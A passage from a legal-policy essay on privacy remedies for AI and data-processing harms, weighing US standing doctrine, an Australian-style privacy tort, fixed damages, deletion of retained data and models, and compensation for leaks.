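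Caps and tiers would change what a claimant can win but not whether a federal court will hear her. A claimant who wants an injunction must face a sufficiently imminent risk of harm, which is why Derek Gubala could not make Time Warner delete his old records. The law is less settled on claims to a defendant's profits. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit accepted that Facebook users had a stake in profits from tracking them even if they had lost no money, but a judge in California rejected a similar argument from *USA Today* readers in 2026.

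Congress probably can't make defendants disprove standing in federal court. But it could require companies to keep logs and give people copies on request, so that someone like Thele could identify, before suing, the messages an AI system had read.

The liability Cofone proposes would work in federal court only for harms that resemble traditional ones. In a passage that Solove and Citron quote, the *TransUnion* majority warned judges not to relax this requirement to suit "contemporary, evolving beliefs" about which suits they should hear.

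An Australian-style tort would probably fit Article III best. American judges have long heard claims for intrusion, and MinterEllison's *Statutory tort for serious invasions of privacy comes into force* considers their "highly offensive" test similar to Australia's requirement of seriousness. A claimant who met the Australian test would therefore often have an injury that a federal judge could recognise, even if she could not prove damage. The tort would add little for people whose information is too ordinary to meet the American test, since an Australian court might well find the invasion of their privacy trivial too.

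### Inference

A company that profiles its users does so deliberately and uses the same software on all of them. One order or fine can therefore change the practice for everybody, without a judge having to work out how each person felt about it. If the company sells advertising based on what it infers about users, it should also surrender those earnings, so that it doesn't profit from breaking the rule even if no user can prove a loss.

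Fixed damages are especially risky for language models, which make inferences in almost every reply. A model may infer that a user is new to a subject, has children or is in a hurry, and most users would want it to. A legislature that wanted fixed damages would do better to limit them to sensitive inferences that a company records and uses for something other than answering the question. Washington State's health data law already makes a similar distinction between using health information to provide a service and using it for other purposes.

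Ana would have little chance of enforcing any of this herself in an American federal court, so enforcement would depend on the FTC, the states and state courts.

### Retention

While data stays inside the company, the useful remedy is to delete it. Ana should not have to show an injury to ask for that, and only the company can prove it has complied. A payment makes less sense, because the record may never harm her if it never leaks, and she can claim for the exposure if it does.

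That argument assumes the company will still be able to pay when data leaks. A start-up that collects millions of health profiles and then goes bankrupt won't be able to. This is a good reason to let regulators fine companies for keeping data too long, before anything has gone wrong.

Models are harder to deal with because deleting one takes it away from everyone who uses it lawfully. It seems reasonable to reserve that penalty for companies that knowingly trained a model on data they had no right to use. In other cases, a regulator could require the company to block the information from appearing in the model's output and leave it out of the next model. The company should have to show that the block works, even against someone trying to get around it. None of this would satisfy Ana completely if the company had already published the model for download, since it can't recall the copies.

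### Exposure

A court order can't make a stranger forget what he read, so damages matter more once information has leaked. The company can usually count the people it exposed, which makes a modest automatic payment practical. The payment should be higher for exposing a pregnancy than for exposing an email address, and people who can prove a larger loss should be able to claim that as well. Article III standing is also easiest to establish for leaks, at least when an outsider has seen something private.

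Australia's requirement of recklessness seems wrong for leaks. Most leaks are accidents, and the invented example shows why a company needs a reason to prevent them. The GDPR's rule, which makes the company prove that it was not responsible, is better.

A fixed payment deters violations only when many people are exposed. If Ana's company owed her €100 for showing her profile to one stranger, paying her would cost less than having an engineer look for the fault. Pressure to fix the fault would have to come from a regulator that could find out how many other profiles it had exposed.
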